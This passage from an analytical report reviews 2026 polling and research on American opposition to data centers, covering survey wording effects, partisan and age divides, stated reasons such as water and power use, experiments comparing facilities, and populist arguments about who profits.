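| Annenberg Public Policy Center, Jun-Jul | Local area | 61% | 14% | 25% | 81% |
| BTW Media (Politico's poll), Jul | Within three miles | 41% | 24% | 35% | 63% |
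| ITIF, Aug | Own community | 46% | 26% | 28% | 64% |
| Rasmussen Reports, Nov | Own community | 57% | 35% | 8% | 62% |

Raw opposition to data centers near the respondent ranges from 41 to 71 percent, a spread of 30 points. Counting only people who took a side narrows the spread to 19 points. This adjustment is rough, because a neutral option can attract more lukewarm supporters than lukewarm opponents. That may be why Annenberg, which let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, has the highest figure in the column.

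The gap can be even larger when a question forces a choice. Politico found 28 percent opposed in January 2026. That same month, 62 percent of respondents to Marquette's national survey said the costs of data centers outweighed the benefits, according to The Center Square's *Poll*. Someone can hold that view without objecting to a particular data center.

Distance strongly affects opposition to data centers, but it doesn't explain why opposition was low in Politico's poll. In Change Research's April survey, opposition rose from 53 percent for data centers across the country to 65 percent locally and 73 or 74 percent near home. By that pattern, Politico's wording, "within three miles", should have produced more opposition than "in your area", but it produced less. Public First conducted both Politico's poll and the ITIF poll, which also found low opposition, so the firm's methods or pool of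 respondents are a more likely cause.

Mentioning AI made little difference to the answers in Change Research's poll. One version of the question said that data centers power technologies "such as artificial intelligence", and the other said that they store information and process data. National opposition was 4 points higher in the version that mentioned AI, and the local answers hardly differed. If half of the 2,702 respondents saw each version, 4 points is about the size of the sampling error.

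Naming AI as a data center's only purpose has a larger effect. When Public First asked about building more data centers in America for online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42 percent were in favor and 24 percent against. For data centers that train AI models, 31 percent were in favor and 33 percent against. ITIF's press release incorrectly describes the first result as majority support.

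Some polls cover registered voters and others cover all adults, but this probably explains little. Gallup's figure for all adults in March was 6 points higher than Change Research's local figure for registered voters a month later.

Sponsors influence poll results mostly by choosing which answers to offer. In July, ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, gave voters a middle option in its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), and 42 percent agreed that data centers bring benefits but should disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules. Another 29 percent said communities should limit construction, and 14 percent said they should support it. The most popular answer was close to ARI's own position. Climate Power, which campaigns for clean energy, found in *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) that voters favored data centers by 25 points if clean energy powered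 them. Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, concluded in June that opposition was not yet a majority view, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026).

These results could all be right. By the fall of 2026, about half of Americans opposed a nearby data center even in a poll where many took no side, and perhaps another fifth would have said they opposed it if pressed to choose. In a SurveyMonkey poll for Decision Desk that TechRadar covered, 69 percent were opposed.

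### Republicans and Democrats

Most Republicans oppose local data centers, but Democrats are more likely to oppose them, and to do so strongly. Gallup found that 63 percent of Republicans, 74 percent of independents and 75 percent of Democrats were opposed, including 39 percent of Republicans and 56 percent of Democrats who were strongly opposed. In the Pew survey, 54 percent of Republicans, 68 percent of Democrats and 81 percent of liberal Democrats said they would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area (Pogorelec, 2026, *Americans' views on data centers have turned more negative*).

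This partisan gap is new. The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025) reported that in October 2025, 53 percent of Republicans, 55 percent of independents and 56 percent of Democrats in Wisconsin thought the costs of data centers were greater than the benefits. Wisconsin Radio Network's *New Marquette Law School Poll Regarding Data Centers* (2026) reported that by February only 15 percent of Democrats thought the benefits were greater, compared with 45 percent of Republicans. This implies that about 85 percent of Democrats and 55 percent of Republicans thought the costs were greater. Nearly all of the change over those four months came from Democrats and independents.

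Republican opinion shifted later. Between January and August 2026, the share of Republicans who told Pew that data centers harm the quality of life nearby rose from 24 to 42 percent. In Politico's polls, support for data centers among Trump voters fell from 45 to 34 percent between January and July, while opposition among Harris voters rose from 33 to 53 percent.

*America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, by Teirstein and Yoder in Grist, cites a survey in which 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed a local data center, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans. On most environmental questions, moderate Republicans are closer to Democrats than conservative Republicans are. Anthony Leiserowitz, who directs Yale's program on climate change communication, told Grist he wasn't sure he had ever seen a chart like it. Conservative Republicans may be more likely to live in the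 rural areas where developers want to build, which could explain the gap. But if the survey had around 300 people in each group, a 9-point gap would barely exceed the sampling error. Heatmap found a small difference in the other direction on a related question, with 40 percent of Republicans who identify as MAGA blaming data centers "a lot" for higher power bills, compared with 45 percent of other Republicans.

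### Age and place

Young adults, who usually adopt new technology first, are at least as hostile to data centers as older people. In Annenberg's survey, 70 percent of people under 30 opposed local data centers, compared with 57 percent of those 65 and older. Heatmap also found the strongest opposition among people aged 18 to 34. The gap was much smaller in Gallup's March figures, at 74 percent for that age group and 69 percent for people 55 and older, and Gallup didn't consider it meaningful.

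Rural opinion matters more than the number of rural voters would suggest, because developers plan to put most new data centers in rural areas. So far, 87 percent of operating data centers are in urban areas, according to *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Hatfield 2026). Between January and August, the share of rural residents who told Pew that data centers are bad for the environment rose from 32 to 50 percent. They were still less negative than the country as a whole, but the gap narrowed from 7 points to 4. In Texas, a majority of voters and nearly two-thirds of rural residents opposed data centers in their community in June, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. Nationally, however, Gallup found no meaningful difference between urban and rural residents.

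Opposition in Gallup's poll was highest in the Midwest (76 percent) and the South (75 percent), followed by the East (68 percent) and the West (63 percent). This doesn't match the pattern of electricity price increases, which were largest in California. Comparisons between single states are less reliable. In Ohio, according to Pluribus News, Emerson College found 55 percent opposed in April, and Fox News found 65 percent about two months later with a question that mentioned AI.

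Fortune (2026) reported that only 8 percent of Americans say they know for sure that there is a data center near their home, although 38 percent live within five miles of one. Most opponents either don't live near a data center or don't know that they do, so these polls mostly measure what people expect from one and are weak evidence about what it is like to live next to one.

### Other countries

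Public First asked people in 15 large countries whether they supported building more data centers. Support was lowest in the United States, at 26 percent. It was about a third in Britain, Germany and France, 65 percent in India and 74 percent in Nigeria, according to TechInformed.

Public First's slides *The opposition to data centers* (2026) overstate the case when they call the opposition "a uniquely American phenomenon". The US differs from three European countries by about 7 points, and supporters are a minority in those countries too. The gap with India and Nigeria is far larger, but online surveys there tend to reach educated city dwellers, who may expect to gain more from the technology.

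According to the slides, Democrats also account for much of the difference between Americans and Europeans. This fits the party trends in the United States and suggests that Republicans may not be very different from Europeans on this question. The survey covers only one year, so it can't show whether European opinion is following the same trend with a slight delay.

### Votes, and whether the mood will last

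People can dislike data centers without basing their vote on them. Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) reports what likely voters named as their most important issue in July. Threats to democracy came first with 28 percent, followed by the economy (27 percent), immigration (16 percent) and healthcare (13 percent). All other issues combined, including data centers, drew at most 16 percent, though some who chose the economy may have been thinking of their power bills.

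The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a July Quinnipiac University poll in which only 24 percent of Pennsylvania voters approved of Governor Josh Shapiro's handling of data centers, but 56 percent approved of him overall.

Politico's October poll seems to show a larger effect. In it, 47 percent said they would be more likely to support a Democrat who opposed a local data center, and 36 percent said the same of a Republican. Such questions exaggerate the effect, because people use them to say they like the position. The 11-point difference between two candidates with the same position also suggests that party still matters. And 46 percent didn't know where their own House candidate stood on the issue. According to RealClearPolitics' *Data Center Backlash Becomes September Surprise*, Republican pollster Brent Buchanan doubted that people vote on data centers themselves and thought they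 wanted to know that politicians were listening.

Opinion that changed this quickly could change again. Franklin thinks it shifted so fast because voters heard almost entirely from opponents. If so, a serious industry campaign could win some voters back. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a June memo for Climate Power, also calls voters' views "deeply fluid", though it was written to persuade politicians that clean energy could change those views.

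Evidence is mixed on whether better information would improve public opinion of data centers. In a June CBS News poll, the less people felt they knew about data centers, the less likely they were to favor one (Miller 2026, *CBS poll*). But between January and August, the share of Americans who had heard a lot about data centers rose from 25 to 35 percent while opinion worsened. What they heard probably differed from the industry's own account.

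Opposition could also persist among Democrats but fade among Republicans. Alex Beauchamp of the advocacy group Food and Water Watch told Teirstein and Yoder that this happened with fracking, which many Republicans opposed at first. Politico's January poll had already found that views shifted noticeably when the question linked data centers to President Trump, according to E&E News. Nuclear power is a less encouraging precedent for the industry. Opposition to a local plant was 63 percent in 2001 and took 25 years to fall 10 points.

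## 2026: surveys and experiments on why people object

Most people who oppose a nearby data center give practical reasons, such as the water and electricity it would use. Some researchers believe these are their real reasons, while others think people mainly object to AI itself or to the companies that stand to profit from it.

These explanations predict different things. If people fear for their own bills and surroundings, opposition should grow as they come to expect more harm, and shrink when a developer can rule out that harm. If they object to AI itself, those with the most negative views of it should be the most opposed, and views of AI should have worsened as opposition grew. If they object to who profits, they should dislike the companies about as much as the data centers and resist other things those companies build.

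### Not in my back yard

People who resist local building are usually called NIMBYs, short for "not in my back yard". A NIMBY opposes something nearby but would accept it elsewhere. Change Research asked about data centers both near home and across the country, so its surveys allow a rough count of NIMBYs. In March 2025, 40 percent of respondents opposed a data center near home and 14 percent opposed them nationally. If everyone who opposed them nationally also opposed one near home, 26 percent of respondents were NIMBYs, about two-thirds of local opponents. By April 2026, about 73 percent opposed one near home and 53 percent opposed them nationally. On the same assumption, about 20 percent were NIMBYs, a little over a quarter of local opponents.

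So the growth in opposition came from people who don't want data centers anywhere, while NIMBYs did not become more common. In *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026) report that 35 percent of the 2,187 people they surveyed in March supported a national ban, 20 percent opposed one, and the rest weren't sure.

In a May survey of 6,872 registered voters by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, 34 percent opposed a data center near their home but 49 percent supported a moratorium on new ones, Axios reported. A temporary halt is easier to agree to than a flat refusal, but if voters objected only to data centers near their own homes, more would have opposed a local one than supported a moratorium.

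People can oppose data centers everywhere without opposing AI. Data centers in Virginia can raise electricity bills in New Jersey through PJM's capacity auction, so a New Jersey resident who cares only about money has a reason to oppose them.

Milltown's most quoted finding is that only 8 percent of opponents know of a data center near their home, but the figure for all Americans is also 8 percent. If both figures are right, opponents live no farther from data centers than anybody else. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, nevertheless presents the finding as a sign that the opposition comes from people who live elsewhere.

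The Pew Research Center found that living near a data center has little effect on what people think of it, or on their beliefs about its effects on energy costs, jobs and the environment. This is good evidence that personal experience didn't turn most opponents against data centers. But it is a poor test of whether they fear the costs, because people can fear something they haven't experienced, and any rate increase would also reach customers who live far away.

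### The reasons people give

In April 2026, Gallup asked opponents to explain their objections in their own words. According to *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18 percent who mentioned water and 18 percent who mentioned energy. Sixteen percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned effects on local quality of life, such as traffic, and a similar share mentioned economic harms.

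Fortune (2026) described that last group as people worried about higher utility bills, but Gallup's category also covers the general cost of living and the use of taxpayers' money for construction. Some of the people who wrote that data centers use too much energy were probably thinking of their bills, while others had blackouts or carbon emissions in mind. It is therefore impossible to tell from the answers exactly how many people object because of money.

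A different comparison suggests that money isn't the main concern. In Gallup's March poll, 78 percent of people who worried about the quality of the environment opposed a local data center, compared with 52 percent of those who didn't. Among people who worried about the availability and affordability of energy, 73 percent were opposed, compared with 65 percent of those who didn't worry about it. If bills were the main motive, that 8-point gap should be much wider. Party may explain part of the environmental gap, since Democrats worry more about the environment.

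In the Caltech survey by Clark, Halsey and Alvarez, more than 45 percent of respondents chose electricity use as their biggest environmental concern about data centers, 27 percent chose water use, 12 percent groundwater contamination and 5 percent noise. But the question was about environmental concerns, so respondents had little room to say that they disliked AI or its owners.

The *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, surveyed more than 3,200 adults in June. Opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment", while supporters wrote about jobs, community and the future. Republicans and Democrats both used "water" and "power" most. The survey also asked people to rate how much five factors, including AI development, had influenced them. Close to 80 percent of both supporters and opponents said that all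 five had. That result is less informative than it looks, because few people will tell a pollster that a sensible consideration had not influenced them.

Heatmap's polling provides the best evidence that beliefs about costs changed along with opposition. It gave voters about a dozen possible causes of rising electricity prices and asked how much they blamed each one. In August 2025, 28 percent blamed the construction of new data centers "a lot", which put it near the bottom of the list. By May 2026 more than half did, and data centers were at the top. The share roughly doubled in every party. It was highest among people aged 18 to 34, at 67 percent, and lowest among those over 65, at 44 percent.

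These beliefs don't follow actual bills closely. People blamed data centers most often in every region except the West, where data centers trailed the oil and gas industry by one point. Wildfires did far more than data centers to raise bills in California, so Westerners must have learned to blame data centers from the news or from other people. People who already dislike data centers will also readily pick them from a list of culprits, so opposition may have caused some of the increase in blame.

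Pew's figures show the same problem. Between January and August 2026, Kennedy reports, the share of Americans who said data centers were mostly bad for the environment rose from 39 to 54 percent, and the share who said they were mostly bad for local jobs rose from 15 to 24 percent. Fear of a higher power bill can't directly explain why more people think data centers are bad for jobs. These questions probably also measure a general dislike of data centers, which affects people's answers about any particular effect.

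### Whether to believe the reasons

Andy Masley, a blogger who has written at length against what he calls the data center panic, thinks the stated reasons are mostly the real ones. He notes that Gallup put 14 percent of opponents under one heading about AI and 13 percent under another. Since the same person could appear under both, between 14 and 27 percent of opponents mentioned AI, and at least 73 percent didn't. He also cites a July Fox News poll in which most voters chose an immediate effect of the buildings as their primary reason.

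Masley traces the backlash to years of news stories about water and power use, many of which gave large numbers with nothing to compare them to. He argues that by the time developers proposed data centers in more places, educated people already assumed the centers were bad for a community. He admits that this conclusion is convenient for him and that he could be "getting this one pretty wrong". But he also worries about dangerous AI, and says he would find it more satisfying if the public secretly did too.

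*The American People Really Hate Data Centers*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the opposite view. It argues that physical effects can't be the main objection, because data centers now have less support than coal plants, which kill people living nearby. It adds that arguments about costs and benefits win over only a few percent of the public. The comparison with coal is weaker than it sounds, because people respond to the harms they have heard about, and many have heard more about data centers and water than about deaths from coal smoke. Coal plants also supply electricity to the area.

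Tests of persuasive messages seem to contradict the essay, but their results include everyone who reports feeling more supportive of data centers, even a strong opponent who becomes a slightly milder one. When the Rainey Center, a right-leaning group, told voters about upgrades to the grid, 42 percent said they became more supportive, for a net gain of 33 points. A message about technology companies' pledge to cover their own power costs had a net gain of 22 points. Masley had cited a similar 31-point gain, from telling voters that a data center would recycle its water, but retracted it after a reader pointed out the same problem. Messages could easily soften a third of voters and still move only a few percent from one side to the other.

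### How much do beliefs about prices matter?

Stephen Ansolabehere, a professor of government at Harvard, tried to measure how much each belief about data centers matters to support for them. For a Harvard/MIT survey in November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they would support a large facility in their area. It also asked how they expected the facility to affect quality of life, economic growth, long-term jobs, pollution and the price of electricity. Sixty-six percent expected a data center to raise electricity prices and 8 percent expected it to lower them. People who expected lower prices were 36 points more likely to support a data center than those who expected higher ones, according to the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026).

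That gap can't all be due to prices, because people who expect higher bills tend to expect other harms too. Ansolabehere therefore used a statistical model that in effect compares people who agree about pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life but disagree about prices. In this comparison, the gap fell by about half, to roughly 18 points. Beliefs about quality of life had the strongest connection with support. The Salata Institute describes them as nearly three times as important as anything else in the survey, while Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* reported that they were twice as important as electricity prices.

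Both ratios could understate the importance of price, because higher bills can themselves make life in a place worse. For example, say that expecting higher bills directly lowers a person's chance of supporting a data center by 10 points. It also makes the person 40 points more likely to think that life in the area would get worse, and that belief lowers support by 50 points. The indirect effect of price is then 0.4 × 50, or 20 points, and its full effect is 30 points. In a model that holds quality of life constant, only the direct 10 points would be counted as the effect of price, and the other 20 would be attributed to quality of life.

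The comparison is also biased toward "quality of life", because asking whether a data center would make the area a better place to live is almost the same as asking whether someone wants it there. The two answers are bound to match. Electricity prices are a separate factual question, and people who agree about them can still disagree about the project.

The effect of price could also be smaller than 18 points if people who dislike data centers for other reasons are more likely to believe the centers raise bills. The original 36-point gap depends on the 8 percent who expected lower prices, about 80 people, so sampling error alone could move it by roughly 10 points.

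The survey is more useful as a record of opinion before most people turned against data centers. About 40 percent supported one in their area and 32 percent opposed it, although two-thirds already expected higher electricity prices. Nearly two-thirds also expected long-term jobs, and almost as many expected economic growth. Expecting higher bills was evidently not enough to make most people oppose a data center while they also expected benefits from it.

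### Data centers, warehouses, reactors and landfills

*The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) describes an experiment by the University of Virginia institute that also centers on expected benefits. The researchers randomly assigned each of 809 American adults to consider one of four facilities within 10 miles of their home: a data center, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill. People liked the warehouse most, followed by the nuclear plant, the data center and the landfill.

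The researchers then asked how much the facility would benefit the respondents themselves, their neighborhood, their town or city, their state and the country. Respondents expected less local benefit from a data center than from any of the other three facilities, but they expected it to benefit the country almost as much as a nuclear plant would. The data center was the only facility whose expected benefits kept growing with distance from home.

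People also wrote down what came to mind. A third of those who considered a warehouse mentioned jobs, always favorably. Of those who considered a data center, 15 percent mentioned jobs, and a fifth of that group doubted there would be any. About 200 people considered each facility, so the doubters numbered only around six, but the difference between a third and 15 percent is large enough to take seriously. People who considered a nuclear plant wrote mostly about safety. Respondents rated data center developers the most opportunistic of the four kinds of builder, meaning the most willing to break promises or hurt the community to get ahead.

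The UVA National Security Institute, which regards data centers as vital to national security, concludes in its *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) that people who evaluate a data center are "passing judgment on the AI industry at large". Maura Austin, one of the researchers, said that people are "channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner, 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

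The experiment doesn't establish that. Random assignment makes the four groups comparable, so the type of facility must account for the differences in their answers. But a data center differs from a warehouse in many ways. It uses more power and water, employs fewer people and has a different purpose, and the experiment doesn't show which of these differences people disliked. Cole reports that people's willingness to accept a facility depended largely on the benefits they expected for their town. That fits an ordinary worry about what a town gains and loses, and it is reasonable to expect few benefits from a data center, given how few people work in one.

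To isolate AI's effect on opposition, researchers would have to vary only a data center's purpose. Public First came close by naming different purposes for new data centers, and opposition was 9 points higher when the purpose was training AI models. That difference is much smaller than the 29-point rise in opposition that Heatmap recorded in nine months.

### Views of AI barely moved

Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys found that opposition to a local data center rose by 12 points in about four months between early spring and early summer of 2026. Growing dislike of AI probably did not cause that rise, because views of AI changed little over the same period. The share of people who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country in the next ten years went from 42 to 39 percent, which is within the margin of error. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate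 AI stayed at about two-thirds.

Annenberg also compared people by how often they used AI. Among those who hadn't used it in the past month, 54 percent expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29 percent of heavy users. Yet 64 percent of nonusers and 60 percent of heavy users opposed a local data center. If a low opinion of AI were the main reason for opposing data centers, opposition should differ by more than 4 points between the two groups. Age may hide part of the connection between opinions of AI and opposition to data centers, since people under 30 are the most opposed and may also use AI more than older people.

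Annenberg found that opposition to data centers rose while views of AI stayed flat. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause of the rise, but existing dislike of AI could still have contributed. Millions of people already disliked AI in 2025 but had no opinion about data centers. As they heard more about the buildings and what was inside them, they could have turned against data centers without thinking any worse of AI.

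The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) reports on an online survey of 1,007 likely voters in June. With no AI-specific rules, 57 percent wanted to keep a local data center out and 21 percent would allow it. With safety guardrails attached, those figures were 38 percent and 47 percent.

The institute favors stricter AI rules, and its question suits that purpose. "Safety guardrails" sounds hard to oppose, and respondents couldn't compare it with other conditions, such as a guarantee on power bills or a limit on noise. Another attractive condition might have reduced opposition just as much. The institute also describes the result as majority support, though 47 percent isn't a majority.

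Even so, the 57 percent is a believable starting point, because it is close to what Annenberg found at about the same time without mentioning rules. Two-thirds of that opposition remained when respondents were offered guardrails. If people opposed data centers mainly because they wanted control over AI, more of them should have accepted.

### Do people object to who profits?

Milltown Partners concluded that opposition comes from "broader concerns about AI, Big Tech, and economic fairness", according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition* (2026). Milltown's own figures support that only partly, because energy bills were the most common concern. Bove reports that 67 percent of voters pointed to rising energy bills, 59 percent to the prospect that corporations would keep most of the gains from AI, and about half to local environmental effects. Milltown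 also sells communications advice to the companies concerned, so it has some interest in treating the backlash as a problem of image and trust.

Masley found little support for the idea that people oppose data centers to punish technology companies. The phrase "Big Tech" polls badly, but Americans like most of the companies that build the largest data centers. Five percent strongly disapprove of Google, 7 percent of Microsoft and 8 percent of Amazon. Meta is less popular, with 22 percent strongly disapproving, but more people like Facebook than dislike it. People who wanted to hurt Amazon could also oppose its warehouses, but warehouses are among the most popular buildings in both the Virginia experiment and ITIF's survey.

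This is a good argument against the idea that people simply want revenge on the companies, but a weaker one against the idea that they object to unfairness. A person can be happy with Amazon's deliveries and still think it wrong for a town to give up land and power for a project whose profits go elsewhere. Warehouses are a weak test of the fairness explanation because people expect them to give the town something back.

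Other surveys suggest that the complaint about profits is hard to separate from the complaint about costs. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* compared two replies to the argument for building more data centers. A call to protect consumers and the environment and make technology companies "pay their fair share" did 40 points better than a call to slow or stop construction. The more popular reply appeals equally to someone who wants a lower bill and someone who resents a rich company for avoiding one. *What's in It for Me*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, also found that people don't trust technology companies or the government to protect their interests. Someone who feels that way has little reason to believe a developer's promise about jobs or bills.

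### What opponents write on Reddit

Surveys can miss objections that the pollster didn't think of. In *The Infrastructure Divide*, Koyama, Chen and Saxena (2026) looked for such objections in 798 Reddit posts about data centers. They used a language model to label each post as for, against or neither, then grouped the 243 opposing posts by argument.

| Main argument | Share of opposing posts |
|---|---|
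| Use of scarce water and electricity | 42.8% |
| Contested approvals and secrecy | 34.2% |
| Calls for a pause or moratorium | 12.8% |
| Who benefits and who bears the costs | 8.2% |
| Unassigned | 2.1% |

None of these groups is about AI itself, partly because of the method. The researchers told the model to count a post as opposed if it raised concerns about resources, money or health, or reported that a data center had been rejected. No rule covered posts that attacked AI, so the model could have put some of them among the 57 percent of posts with no stance. The researchers also grouped the model's short explanations of its labels, not the posts. The groups shared much of their vocabulary, and "electricity" was among the top terms in three of the four.

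The sample has other limits. Reddit's users aren't typical of the public, some of the posts are about Canada, and the data end in January 2026, before much of the turn in opinion. The shares count posts rather than people, so a few angry users can have a large effect. The most popular opposing posts mostly shared a handful of national news stories, including Senator Bernie Sanders' call for a pause.

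The large group of posts about approvals and secrecy doesn't fit neatly under costs, AI or profits, because these posts objected to how officials and developers made the decision. One complained that the government of New Brunswick, in Canada, was warning residents about power shortages while trying to attract a 400 MW data center. National polls seldom offer this kind of objection as an answer, so they could easily underestimate how common it is.

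### How the motives combine

Fear of local harm best explains why opposition grew. More people came to believe that data centers raise bills, damage the environment and make a place worse to live in, while views of AI stayed about the same. Among these harms, higher bills probably matter less than the political debate suggests. When opponents explain their views in their own words, they mention water as often as energy, and in the Harvard/MIT survey price mattered no more than pollution or jobs.

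But fear of harm doesn't explain why people would rather have a nuclear plant than a data center. Every large facility has drawbacks, and people put up with many of them in return for jobs, electricity or somewhere to take the trash. A data center offers a town few permanent jobs, and many people don't want more of the AI it would run. Residents also distrust developers and so discount what they promise. On this account, dislike of AI and its owners matters mainly because it leaves people seeing fewer benefits to outweigh the drawbacks. That would explain why most opponents don't mention AI, and why support still falls when people are told the building is for AI.

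Activists may have a different mix of reasons. Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, told Bove that some people fight data centers even when there are none nearby. "What they oppose is AI," he said, because they see stopping data centers as a way to stop its development. Vila tracks organized opponents, who could hold much stronger views of AI than the average opponent in Gallup's poll.

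Spotlight PA (2026) reports that people join the same local fight against a data center for different reasons, such as light pollution, greenhouse gases or the fear that AI threatens human existence. According to Data Center Watch, Republican officials more often object to tax incentives and strain on the grid, and Democrats to environmental effects. But in Box Elder County, Utah, where Donald Trump won nearly 80 percent of the vote in 2024, rural conservatives are fighting a 40,000-acre project because of what it might do to the shrinking Great Salt Lake.

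## 2026: resentment of technology owners and the argument about class

In June 2026, more than 500 people filled an event center in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, to organize against data centers and the "oligarchs" behind them, according to Wisconsin Examiner's *Hundreds of Western Wisconsin Residents Gather to Reject Data Centers* (2026). When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons that April, they mostly mentioned water, energy and pollution. But by then activists, magazine writers and politicians were combining such complaints into a single argument that data centers take from ordinary people and give to billionaires.

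### How the argument goes

The New Republic, a left-leaning magazine, published an oral history in which residents of eight states make this argument. The argument starts with the harm to the town. Jason Haley, who lives near a power plant in Mississippi run by Elon Musk's company xAI, can hear the turbines indoors.

The town gets few jobs in return, and the profits go elsewhere. Dan Caruso of Indiana calculated that the 400 permanent workers planned for an Amazon campus, divided among 16 buildings and five shifts, would come to five people per building at a time. Jane, a sheet metal worker who has helped build several data centers in Oregon, said they were "great for the CEOs and uppers like that" but bad for local people and their land.

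Finally, officials negotiate all this in private. The Indiana project had at least three names, and Caruso said the officials who met with Amazon signed nondisclosure agreements about its water use. In Wisconsin, Christine LeJeune heard the mayor say a project was in its very early stages, then learned from public records that he had already been in contact with the developer. Secrecy makes people suspect that officials knew the deal was bad and sided with the company, and they may find that harder to forgive than the bad deal itself.

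Jasmine Sun, a San Francisco journalist, found the same suspicion in Wisconsin and Michigan while reporting the essay *No Data Centers in My Backyard*. Residents responded to promises about cooling systems, taxes and jobs with "I don't believe them." Some had become distrustful because of Foxconn, an electronics maker whose promised Wisconsin factory fell far short of its announced size. According to Garimella, Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan congressional candidate, told Sun that a town gives up its power and water so that someone else can "ask meaningless questions and queries to your ChatGPT". Sun concluded that the movement was more about populism than AI.

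The people quoted in The New Republic are fighting data centers, and some repeat alarming estimates, such as a nearly 30-degree rise in nighttime temperatures in part of Utah. Their accounts are better evidence of how opponents reason than of what data centers do.

The argument is mostly right about jobs and secrecy, but it oversimplifies where the money goes. In PJM's capacity market, most of the extra money households pay goes to the owners of existing power plants, and technology companies pay the higher price too. Tax exemptions like Georgia's transfer money to the companies more directly. Some people nearby also gain. Jane called data centers "good money for people in my trade". In Abilene, Texas, a woman named Tracie said a rent increase had forced her widowed daughter-in-law out of a house, and that it was the daughter-in-law's own family who wanted to "make hay while we can."

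### Vineland, New Jersey

Andrew and Stevi Groetsch started building a house across from farmland in Vineland in 2021. One night in September 2025, Andrew was reading their daughter a bedtime story when he noticed her windows vibrating. Aronoff (2026) reports in *The Big Greedy Data Center Next Door* that the cause was a hum from a data center about a mile away. DataOne runs it for Nebius, a Dutch firm that will supply Microsoft with computing power under a five-year deal worth up to $19.4 billion. The facility will need at least 300 MW, nearly double what the city's power plants can generate.

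Groetsch complained to Aronoff about the noise, the money the couple had just spent on the house and the taxes they pay. The magazine's introduction to the article says data centers may be a perfect example of "an economy built to benefit the already rich."

Public money helped turn complaints like these into a movement. In December 2025 the city council voted on a loan of over $6 million to pay for construction cranes. According to SJ Climate News, residents began coming to meetings after hearing that the city was lending to a wealthy private project, and 48 people spoke at the December 23 meeting. The loan was about 0.03 percent of the Microsoft deal's maximum value, and the company would have to repay it. But it was easy to understand, and it came from the city government that residents expected to protect them.

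DataOne's chief executive described the project's progress as "fast" at a town hall in January 2026, when the building was already well under way. The Pinelands Alliance, an environmental group, objected to the meeting's timing in *A Town Hall Too Late* (2026). Drone footage later showed the site running on dozens of gas generators without permits, according to Simon's *New Jersey's largest data center accused of 'violating federal law'* (2026). Residents could be angry about these events without believing a theory about billionaires, but the events probably made the theory more convincing.

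### What Blue Rose Research found

Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), which Climate Power published in March, is the best test of the billionaire argument as a political message. In December 2025, the Democratic polling firm surveyed 6,260 people and asked them to choose between two statements about the country. Sixty-four percent chose the statement that America is rigged for the elite, and 26 percent chose the statement that it is mostly fair to people who work hard.

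The first view was much more common among Kamala Harris's voters (88 percent) than among Donald Trump's (41 percent). A slightly larger share of Trump's voters, 47 percent, thought the country was mostly fair. Most Republicans oppose a local data center, so many of them must do so without believing that the whole economy is rigged.

Blue Rose also showed people random pairs of concerns about data centers and asked which was worse, so an average concern would win about half its matchups. Higher utility costs won 64 percent. Approval without residents' input and the lack of long-term jobs each won 58 percent, and possible public subsidies won 56 percent. The concern that data centers benefit large technology companies more than the community won only 53 percent, close to the bottom of the list and below these concerns about what people themselves might lose.

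The firm then tested messages for candidates for governor. A message attacking "Trump and Big Tech Billionaires" over electricity bills and pollution raised support by 0.6 points and ranked in the 30th percentile of messages. One about a Democratic governor standing up to Big Tech also raised support by 0.6 points and ranked in the 28th percentile. The most effective message, which said that people, not machines, should make important decisions about health care, jobs and legal rights, raised support by 1.9 points. Blue Rose concluded that abstract messages about fairness and corruption were less effective.

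These tests measured support for a candidate rather than dislike of data centers. The billionaire message also mentioned Trump, his donors and pollution, so it is impossible to tell which part failed to persuade voters. Voters who already agreed with it may have had no reason to change their minds. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that widespread resentment of billionaires wins votes.

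The same report suggests that people judge technology companies differently as neighbors than as customers. Most people liked Google and Amazon, but only 26 percent trusted Big Tech companies to protect communities from the effects of data centers, compared with 49 percent for oil and gas companies.

### Politicians of the left and right

Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, had called for a national pause on AI data centers by the end of 2025. He wrote in *We Need a Federal Moratorium on Data Center Construction* (CounterPunch, 2026) that people had first seen the proposal as "a radical, fringe and Luddite idea", and noted that Denver's mayor had just announced a moratorium. He said the local officials were right, because data centers would affect land and water and "drive up electricity costs."

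In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill to halt construction of AI data centers until Congress passed a law ensuring "the safety and prosperity of the American people", according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. The bill won little support in Congress. *Bernie and AOC Pump the Brakes on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, presented the bill as a question of who would share AI's gains. On present plans, according to the article, only "tech capitalists and other members of the economic ultraelite" would.

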